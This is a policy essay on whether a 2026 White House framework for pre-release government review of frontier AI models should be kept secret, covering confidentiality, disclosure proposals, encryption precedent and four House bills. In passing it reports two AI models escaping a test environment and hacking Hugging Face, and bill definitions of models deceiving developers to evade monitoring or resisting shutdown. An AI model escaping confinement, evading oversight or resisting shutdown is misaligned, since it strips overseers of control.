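Companies take a risk when they give officials access to unreleased models. Someone might steal a model's weights, a leaked list of its flaws would help attackers, and a leaked release date would help competitors. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that fears a leak can decline to take part. The government therefore has more reason to promise confidentiality than if it could force companies to cooperate.

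Congress accepted this reasoning in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about threats, partly by exempting what they share from FOIA. Officials relied on that act in their October letter. They also withheld 28 records that identify trusted partners, mostly emails to AI companies, because the names came from confidential customer lists.

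All this concerns what companies hand over and what officials learn from it. The framework is different, since a general set of rules doesn't need to contain any one company's secrets. Officials seem to have recognized this, since according to Bot Mutiny they claimed the confidential business information exemption for the partner records but not for the framework.

A defender of secrecy could answer that companies helped design the terms, and that detailed rules on storage and access might show how a particular developer protects its weights. Officials could remove those details and publish the rest. The general protections are less sensitive. Axios reported, for example, that the framework limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who does. Publishing those two rules would probably do more to reassure developers than to help someone steal a model.

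### Speed

Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a security conference on August 4 that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed whatever process it needed, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wanted a flexible structure for sharing information between government and industry.

Making a binding rule through the usual public process is slow. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) works out how long an American agency would need to make one for AI models. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. If both reviews run their full length, these stages take between seven months and a year, not counting the time the agency needs to write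 the rule and answer the comments.

Collecting information can require another approval. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs permission from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 including the budget office's final review. An agency might have to start again each time it changed its safety requirements. The Biden administration's slow progress on its reporting rule supports their general point.

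Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law. They consider hurried AI development much more dangerous than hurried rules. This is the most developed argument for exempting AI regulators from the usual procedures, but it only partly supports the White House. Mark and Scher have in mind a binding system, in which companies would need the government's approval to release a model, and they think only Congress can create one. They also argue that licensing may have to meet conditions such as clear standards, prompt decisions and court review to survive a free-speech challenge. Those conditions would be hard to meet if companies could not read the standards.

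Speed is a reason to skip the comment period, but not to withhold a finished text, since posting seven pages takes minutes. Agencies that skip comment for security reasons normally still publish the result. In 2003, for example, US aviation authorities took no comments before publishing rules for revoking the certificates of pilots they considered security risks. A federal appeals court accepted in 2004 that taking comments first would have caused an unacceptable delay.

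A slightly stronger argument against publication is that the framework is still evolving. Once a text is public, changes to it can become news, and officials may hesitate to correct a mistake if doing so means admitting it. But organisations often publish changing documents in numbered versions. AI companies do this with their safety policies; Mark and Scher cite version 2 of OpenAI's and version 2.2 of Anthropic's. Besides, only some of the framework has to change with the technology. A threshold may need revising with each generation of models, but a rule on who may open a model's files can probably last for years.

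### Voluntariness

Public procedure exists mainly to protect people whom the government is about to bind, and the framework binds nobody, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline them. A defender could compare the agency and the developer to two businesses that sign a nondisclosure agreement without inviting public comment. Soon after the order, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor concluded that the review would probably work as a classified intelligence function and that no public rulemaking would define it.

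The framework's being voluntary is a strong argument against requiring notice and comment, since general statements of policy are exempt from that procedure. But the comparison with a private contract is limited, because FOIA requires agencies to publish their general statements of policy in the Federal Register unless an exemption applies (5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(1)). If the framework counts as such a statement, its being voluntary does not explain why the public cannot read it.

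A choice is also worth less to companies that have not seen the terms, and those left out of the August briefing had not seen them. According to Mitchell, even some who attended felt they had received little guidance. The framework also affects organisations that never agreed to anything, such as those passed over as trusted partners.

The argument also assumes that companies are free to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, noted that the order does not penalize companies that stay out, but advised clients that refusing might make it harder to win government contracts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the arrangement was a "de facto licensing regime". If Thierer is right, the reason for skipping public procedure largely disappears.

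### Candour

People often speak more freely in private. In late July OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. In the first days of such an incident, a company may not know what happened or who was at fault. It may well tell officials more, and sooner, if it does not expect its first guesses to be published. Officials may also be more willing to admit in private that they do not understand a model.

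The political theorist Simone Chambers gave a more general version of this argument in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004). People who reason before an audience are tempted to flatter it, repeat slogans and defend positions they no longer believe. In private they can concede a point and change their minds. Researchers have since looked for this effect in the transcripts of central bank meetings. But Chambers also warned that people speaking in private no longer have to give reasons that outsiders could accept, so they may bargain over their own interests instead. That danger is probably greater when the people in the room want similar things. At the August 4 briefing, officials met AI developers and a chip maker, and there is no report that hospitals, utilities or independent researchers took part.

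Keeping conversations, drafts and early company reports confidential helps people speak candidly. FOIA has an exemption for advice that officials exchange before making a decision. In October the government applied it to a May draft of the executive order that contains discussion with government lawyers, which is a fairly ordinary use. The government also applied the exemption to the framework, which is harder to defend because the White House had said the framework was complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who also filed a request, called final decisions like this one "textbook public records". The exemption would fit better if the framework were still a draft, as some attendees of the August meeting described it, but companies would then be handing over models under terms that officials had not settled.

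### Who should judge what is safe to publish

Several of the replies above depend on someone being able to separate the dangerous passages from the harmless ones. A defender of the closed framework can object that the public would have to trust officials to do this, and that outsiders may not understand what they are releasing. Once a secret is released, it can't be taken back.

Rahul Sagar, also a political theorist, accepted in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that states need some secrets, and asked who could stop officials from abusing secrecy. Judges usually know less than officials about the harm a disclosure might cause, so they tend to defer. Legislators can read secret documents in closed committees, but the public cannot see those documents and has to trust the legislators too. Sagar concluded that unauthorised disclosures by insiders often do more than formal oversight to expose abuses,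 even though leakers have motives of their own and answer to nobody.

Sagar's argument supports the White House against people who think a court or committee could easily decide which parts of the framework should stay secret. But it also makes it harder for the White House to reassure critics that others are supervising the scheme in private. The order requires little such supervision anyway. As Hickok pointed out, it calls for no unclassified summary to Congress and gives GAO no role. Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents has come from people who attended the briefings and described them anonymously to reporters.

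## The case for publishing the rules and withholding only the tests

Most organised critics of the closed framework want the government to publish the rules around the hacking tests, such as which models the review covers, how long it lasts and who gets a model early. They accept that officials should keep the tests themselves secret.

### The coalition letter

On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more. Fair-housing campaigners and an association of voice actors also signed, but none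 of the large AI developers did.

The signatories seem to want publication for different reasons. Adam Thierer of R Street fears that officials are building a licensing system in private, so for him publication would restrain the government. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants it to restrain the companies. He told Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, that a rulebook can do this only if outsiders know the rules. He compared it to bank regulation, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The signatories might well disagree about the framework after reading it.

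The letter concedes that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but it says the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The last item is vague. It could mean harmless information, such as the deadline for a review, or dangerous information, such as where officials store a model's weights. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* pointed out that the coalition never engages with the best security argument, which is that publishing the rules shows adversaries what officials check. The article answers that an attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review and on what timetable.

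The coalition also argues that whoever controls early access has the power to restrict the public's access. That claim goes further than the June 2026 order, which lets officials help choose who gets a model first but gives them no power to block a release. A more practical argument is that legislators need to see the framework while they write their own rules. The coalition sent copies of the letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

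Seven weeks later, in the Protect Democracy lawsuit, officials rejected the idea behind the letter. According to Bot Mutiny, they said no part of the records could reasonably be separated and released. It is hard to believe this is true of all seven pages, since the published order already gives some of the terms, including the 30-day limit.

### How selective briefing affects the market

A review before release takes time. If a developer knows that its model is covered and when the review will start, it can finish the model earlier, book computing power for later and give customers a realistic release date. In a client note, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to work out whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

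A company that officials have briefed can probably follow that advice, but one they haven't briefed doesn't know the threshold, when the 30 days begin or what state the model should be in when it arrives. It can ask officials whether its model is covered, but only under confidentiality terms it has not read. If it guesses instead, it may set aside a month for a review that never happens, or promise customers a date it cannot keep. It also cannot find out whether officials apply the threshold to everyone alike, as Hickok noted.

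Taking part may also help a company's reputation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, so companies can choose to mention the reviews that make them look good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that officials had examined, even though it could not find out what they had examined it for. Semafor reported that at a meeting in August, officials told companies they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

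How much harm this does depends on whom the framework covers. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. That may be because the review does not apply to them. Axios reported that it covers only closed models, and according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, it would cover only the top American products and exempt cheaper ones. If both reports are right, most of the developers the coalition worries about face no delay. But unless officials publish the scope, which would take only a sentence, those developers have to rely on anonymous leaks to know that, and officials could change the scope without telling them.

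The coalition names no company that has delayed a model or lost a customer because of the secrecy, so its market argument is still a prediction. The Next Web suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the complaint. Officials could do that without publishing anything. The market argument for full publication therefore depends on people officials would not think to invite to a briefing, such as future founders or customers trying to judge what a review is worth.

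### De Mooy's five questions

The coalition's request for disclosure was general. A more detailed proposal, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), had appeared on August 5, the day after the White House briefed companies. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that it is reasonable for a government to review powerful models before release, and proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

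She first argues that officials could keep the technical details of the benchmark classified, but should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides whether a model is covered. A developer should be able to predict that decision before it finishes training the model.

The order allows a review of up to 30 days but does not say whether officials can extend it or what happens when the period ends. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer would be free to release the model. To hold it longer, officials would have to name the law that allowed them to and give their reasons. Every review would end in one of five written decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, release to a limited group, wait a set time for more evidence, or accept a restriction under a named legal power.

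She says that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them, and calls this industrial policy without accountability. Her remedy is the least developed of the five because she evidently wants published criteria but does not suggest any.

De Mooy argues that a developer that thinks a decision is wrong should receive the evidence and reasoning in writing, with only narrow redactions for national security. She says it should also be told how to get a restriction lifted and be able to appeal to a different part of the government. She describes these as minimum rights that companies have in every other regulated field, including export controls. That overstates the case, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

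Finally, she proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, along with an unclassified summary for Congress. If a review ended in a restriction, officials would have to announce the restriction promptly and explain its basis. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they repeatedly failed to report, the scheme would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

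De Mooy asks for more than the coalition, which wants to read an existing document. Several of her remedies would require officials to write new rules. A seven-page framework may well contain no appeal procedure to publish. Written decisions and appeals would also make the review look more like the licensing system the order disclaims and R Street opposes. De Mooy answers that officials already make such decisions without those procedures. She cites the 19 days in the summer when an export control order kept Anthropic's models offline.

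### The encryption precedent

De Mooy's main evidence that the government can publish a trigger and hide its methods comes from export controls. For decades, she writes, the rules have used key length to state which encryption products need the government's attention, and performance to state which computer processors do. Companies could work out their obligations from these numbers while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

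An encryption key is a secret number that unlocks a scrambled message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every value. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* lists the current limits. The main control applies to ordinary (symmetric) encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, and to two other types with keys longer than 512 and 112 bits. An exporter can find the key length in the product's design without knowing how quickly the NSA could break the code.

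Some of these rules also set a public timetable. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), companies could export mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day government review. They knew from the published rule which products needed review and how long to allow for it.

Officials changed the encryption export rules often and in public. *Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1998) revised a December 1996 rule after the public had commented on it. In October 2000, the bureau amended a rule it had published that January and let exporters classify some products themselves, as long as they notified the government (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000). This is evidence that officials can publish a framework while it is still changing.

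The comparison with AI is weaker on the trigger itself, because a designer chooses a key length before building anything, while a developer has to train a model, at least partly, before testing its hacking ability. The result also depends on which tests the developer uses and how hard it tries. Publishing a rule that covers any model scoring above 70 would not help a company that had never seen the benchmark.

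Officials could instead publish a threshold for computing power, as Biden's 2023 order did at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows the threshold before it starts training. But De Mooy regards computing power as a rough screen that becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, one-eighth of the American threshold, to match a model that once took 10²⁶. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous skills with very little computing.

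Another option is to describe the trigger in words, such as the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system without human help. Developers could check for this with their own tests and ask officials about borderline cases. But they might not know whether a model meets the description until late in training, so they would get less warning than De Mooy wants. The precedent therefore supports a public trigger and a public timetable, but not the certainty that encryption companies had.

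### Designing around a published trigger

If officials publish a threshold, companies may build models that stay just below it. How much this matters depends on what the threshold measures. A company can stay under a limit on computing power and still produce a dangerous hacking model. But if the threshold is a capability, a company that really stays below it has built a less dangerous model, which is what officials want. Encryption export rules had a similar effect in the 1990s, when American software companies complied by selling weaker versions of their products abroad. The purpose of those rules was to keep strong encryption at home.

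A company could also try to hide a model's ability from the testers. But it would need to know the test questions to do that reliably, and those would stay secret under this proposal.

De Mooy would use any published threshold only as a first screen. Officials would also test for dangerous capabilities, look for major changes after training and consider how widely the developer planned to release the model, and they would have the authority to update the criteria. One kind of evasion would still be hard to catch, because several models that are each below the threshold may together be able to do something that none could do alone. De Mooy notes that important capabilities increasingly come from such systems. Keeping the threshold secret would not solve this problem, which comes from testing models one at a time.

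The framework is also voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid a review can decline. Only a company that wants to look cooperative without being reviewed has a reason to design around the trigger. Most of the companies best able to build a covered frontier model attended the August briefing. Unless officials omitted the trigger from that briefing, secrecy mainly hides it from companies less able to exploit it.

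### Secrecy that the public can debate

The compromise still needs a principle for deciding what may stay secret. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, offered one in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy". Some policies that citizens want work only if officials keep part of them secret, but that secrecy prevents citizens from judging the hidden part. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, develops Thompson's claim that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness.

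According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson gave two grounds for justifying secrecy. The first is necessity. The second is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", which means that officials may withhold information if the public can debate the decision to withhold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives an example of how the two levels can differ. If police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects will leave beforehand, but the government can still publicly defend its policy of conducting raids.

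Requiring secrecy to be necessary is a weak safeguard on its own. Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that each unforeseen threat gives officials a reason to loosen the standard for what counts as necessary, until it no longer limits them. Much of the protection therefore has to come from open debate about the secrecy.

Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier turned the idea into a test, which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this test, only the details of a policy may be secret, and the public must know they are being withheld. Citizens must also be able to accept or reject the policy beforehand, and to examine the details once officials have carried it out. The framework is publicly known to be withheld, but it fails the last two requirements because officials announced the secrecy without a debate and have promised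 no later review.

It is harder to say whether only "details" are secret. The White House could argue that the June 2026 order is the policy and the framework merely fills it in, and the test doesn't specify how general the public part may be. A sensible approach is to withhold only the items that publication would defeat. That would cover test questions, which are spoiled once published, but not deadlines, which work better when everyone knows them. Pozen similarly argues that people may want the government to keep their personal data secret, but should want the rules for collecting and sharing it to be as open as possible. Companies could reasonably want the same for the models they hand over.

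Sagar doubts that Thompson's approach can restrain officials. The executive decides how much it can safely say in defence of a secret, so it can give reasons too general to argue with, or none. For example, he says, American governments refused for decades to release even the most general information about the intelligence budget. The framework fits his worry quite well, since the White House has given the public almost no reasons for keeping it secret. Thompson's principle helps show which secrets would be justified, but it gives nobody the power to make officials hold the debate.

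In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) looks for outside checks that work without full publication, such as having a judge examine disputed records in private. For secret legal settlements with companies, Bruno suggests publishing totals of cases and alleged harms while keeping the rest confidential.

### One model under a published review

Suppose a small company that was not at the August briefing is building a model that is good at finding software flaws. The table follows the model through the steps in the June 2026 order and adds much of the disclosure De Mooy proposes, none of which the order requires.

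| Step | Public | Congress only | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company checks whether its model is likely to be covered | The capabilities that trigger a review, with a computing limit as an early warning | How officials chose the trigger | The benchmark's tasks and the exact passing score |
| It asks for a decision | Whom to ask and how soon they must answer | The model's name and a summary of the NSA's reasons | The model's results on each task |
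| Officials examine the model | When the 30 days start and end, and what officials may use the model for | Whether any agency used it in its own operations | The flaws it found and the details of any operation |
| The company and officials choose trusted partners | The selection criteria, and how many partners of each type they chose | The partners' names | Normally nothing |
| The review ends | The length and outcome, once the model is out | A full list of reviews and disputes | Technical findings |

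In May the company reads the published description and tests its half-trained model, which breaks into a practice network without help. The company expects the rules to cover the model and writes to the NSA on June 1. Officials have ten days to answer, and on June 11 they designate the model and give written reasons. The company hands the model over on June 15. The officials' 30 days end on July 15, when the trusted partners can start work, and the public launch goes ahead on September 1 as planned. Under the unpublished framework, the company would have known about the 30-day maximum but could not have counted on the other dates.

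Some of the placements are debatable. The model's name stays secret at first because rivals could use it, but that reason no longer applies after launch. Partners' names are harder to place, because the government has withheld them as confidential customer lists and some partners may not want attackers to know that they are testing a powerful model. Even if the names stay out of public view, published criteria would let a hospital that officials passed over see whether it qualified, and Congress could check the names for favouritism.

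The most sensitive rule is probably the one on what officials may do with the model. If it lets the NSA use the model to break into foreign networks, publishing it would reveal this to other governments, though they presumably assume it already. But a company needs to know which uses are allowed before it agrees to take part, which is a good reason to publish the permission and keep any actual use secret.

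Even totals can reveal more than intended when there are few cases. If officials reviewed six models in a year and delayed one, competitors could probably work out which. The loss of secrecy would often be small, because companies such as Google and OpenAI have announced some of their reviews themselves.

Publishing the rules would not tell outsiders whether the tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objects that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. A poor test could go unnoticed for years even if the procedure for using it were public. Officials could reduce that risk by letting outside experts with security clearances examine the benchmark, and by publishing old tasks once software makers had fixed the flaws those tasks rely on.

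## The case that only a legislature should set such rules

If the White House published all seven pages of the voluntary framework, developers could plan around the review, but they would still have no right to appeal a designation, and officials could still rewrite the terms at any time. Some critics therefore want Congress to pass a statute that defines when officials may hold back a model, limits how long they can do so and gives those affected a hearing.

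### The missing statute

A president can impose duties on companies only with power that comes from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* applies the same reasoning to the June 2026 order on AI. The order invokes no statute, so the administration could not lawfully have used it to require licenses, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

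That does not make the framework illegal. On paper it is voluntary, and an agency needs little authority to accept help that a company offers. The lack of a statute matters once officials start giving orders, and even then they may have some law to cite. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic under export control powers that rest on a 2018 statute. Critics can fairly reply that Congress wrote that law to control exports. Congress never specified when officials may take a model off the American market, which was the letter's effect once Anthropic switched off both models.

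### Discretion and favouritism

The political argument is that officials could misuse their discretion over a valuable product. Just Security's article describes a "Chokepoint State", in which an administration controls access to something others need and uses that control to reward allies and punish enemies. Access to covered frontier models could be used this way. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners keep their early access, so officials and a willing developer could in theory restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves as trusted partners, which is sensible because nobody has published criteria for choosing them.

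However, the article warns that a law making the present process mandatory would only entrench the leading companies. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI released a paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. A law that followed the large developers' wishes could give legal force to the favouritism that critics want to prevent.

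Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, combines the legal and political arguments in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that Trump, without explicit authority from Congress, has taken control of what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. His evidence is public events, chiefly OpenAI's limited first launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and the export control order against Anthropic.

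Conner warns of possible abuses but gives no example of one that has happened. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. A president could hold back one company's model while letting through a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. He infers the danger from how the administration has treated its opponents elsewhere, and he concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate.

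The possibility of favouritism is a reasonable argument for legal limits, because legislators often restrict a power before anyone has abused it and secrecy would make a real case hard to find. That possibility is much weaker as evidence that officials are favouring anyone now.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Publishing the framework would solve some of these problems, and the text itself might well answer the first and last questions. But Conner also asks Congress for things that no published framework could supply, including access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to override a restriction. He would leave the president with power over AI models, and thinks Congress may need to grant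 a clear, temporary power to restrict them, with safeguards that apply whichever law officials invoke.

### Four bills

Members of the House put forward four relevant proposals in the summer of 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft whose rules on catastrophic risk became the basis of the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Who must give what to whom | Trigger | Published | Confidential | Appeal | Status, early December 2026 |
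|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large developers open records, staff and systems to licensed auditors, and report incidents to regulators | An audit every six months; any serious incident | Safety plans; risk findings for new models | None reported | None reported | Split into smaller bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers report incidents to Commerce; the largest open records, staff and systems to licensed verifiers | An incident; a review at least every six months | Safety plans, risk reports, redacted audits, final emergency orders | Incident reports; full audits | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
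| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies report incidents to Homeland Security and keep a means of shutting systems down | Loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, or serious harm | Voluntary shutdown standards | Non-public information from companies | A petition to Homeland Security; a federal appeals court | Introduced July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that Commerce designates report to Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents | None reported | Company reports | None reported | Introduced June 25 |

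The four bills deal with what companies must disclose and, in two cases, with when officials may stop a model. None appears to require a developer to give officials an unreleased model for testing, so if any of them passed, the NSA and the developers could probably continue the voluntary framework much as before.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on July 23. It would require anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on a new model's risks by the time they release it. These developers would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

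A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give that organization access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would have to judge whether the safety plan is good enough, while the yearly auditor checks whether the company follows it.

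The verifier sends its report to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials see it. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It has to explain its redactions, and the under secretary can review any that seem too broad. The full report is exempt from FOIA. The September coalition asked for roughly this division between public rules and private technical findings, but here it applies to private verifiers and not to the NSA's review.

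Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The department could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. It would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, or explain in writing why there was no time. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and continue only if the secretary made a new finding.

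If Commerce had used section 8 against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, the company would have received the preliminary reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. Four congressional committees would have had a copy by June 15. Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, and Commerce would have had 30 days from that request to decide. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to show Anthropic the information it relied on and prove its case.

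But the hearing officer would have worked for Commerce. Before a final order, courts could have reviewed the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The real export control order kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days. A provisional order of that length could have begun and ended before the hearing was due, without review by a judge. Commerce would not have had to publish it either, since the publication duty covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The main gains would have been written reasons, a deadline and informed legislators.

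The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an official who used another law for that purpose. Officials could still say that they were acting mainly for a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival. A court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

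On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version. It would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

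#### The other three proposals

The Great American AI Act draft set a single revenue threshold rather than ranking developers by spending. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers above the threshold would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has not formally authorised CAISI. That helps explain how the White House could so easily tell it to stop publishing reports.

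The draft was too broad to move as one bill, since it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, gives the government a stronger power with fewer safeguards. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies must be able to shut those systems down and must report incidents within 15 days. Incidents include cases where a system resists shutdown, hides what it is doing, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million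 in damage.

Under the bill, the homeland security secretary can order a shutdown after deciding that an incident has occurred. The company has no right to a hearing first, and the order has no expiry date. The company can petition the secretary within 48 hours, but it must obey in the meantime, and the petition fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not require a final order before a judge can hear the case.

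The bill requires the government to report to Congress, but not to publish a shutdown order. The company must notify users as far as practicable, so an order against a popular model would soon become public. Officials could use the power only after an incident had happened, not merely because they expected an unreleased model to be dangerous.

As reported, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give the government no power to stop a model. Commerce would decide which models the bill covers, after consulting developers and other experts, and developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the worst incidents. The bill shields the reports from public disclosure. A company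 that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 with Moran as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

### Objections to relying on a statute

Congress is slow. In September Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House AI task force, called the work on the package "a frustratingly slow process". Even after passage, the requirements would take months to apply. If the FRONTIER Act became law in June 2027, Commerce would have until about December to write the main rules, and large developers would have until June 2028 to publish safety plans. The largest companies would have up to a year after Commerce licensed the first available verifier to hire one.

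But Congress can draft quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. That change took seven weeks. The emergency power in section 8 would also be available as soon as the bill became law, because it doesn't depend on the new rules. Delay is a good argument for temporary executive action while Congress works, but a weaker one for an arrangement with no end date, like the current framework.

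A lack of technical staff may be a bigger problem. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. A new House caucus on AI safety plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an AI incident, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That could help in an emergency, but it would leave legislators relying on the people they are supposed to oversee.

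The bills deal with the shortage by handing technical judgements to agencies and private verifiers, who may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned against enacting a federal scheme before its testing methods and certified assessors exist. If the law displaced state rules at once but its own protections took years to build, neither would apply in the meantime. The original FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because it does not delay its limits on state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's revised outline would reduce the problem by leaving stronger state laws in force.

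A statute can also lock in a bad threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, equally dangerous models could fall below the threshold and stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids locking poor testing methods into law. Commerce would license competing verifiers, let them improve their tests and revoke the licences of those whose work failed. This is a good answer on testing methods, but it does not help with the threshold, which determines whether a developer has any obligations.

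Congress could let an agency choose the threshold, which could keep up with the technology better than a fixed number. But Congress would then hand back some of the discretion it set out to limit, and a company would again depend on officials' judgement to know whether the law applied to it. The AI Incident Reporting Act takes this approach by leaving Commerce to designate models, as does the Kill Switch Act, which requires Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The Kill Switch Act at least requires these updates to be made by rule, so outsiders could normally read and comment on them before they were final.

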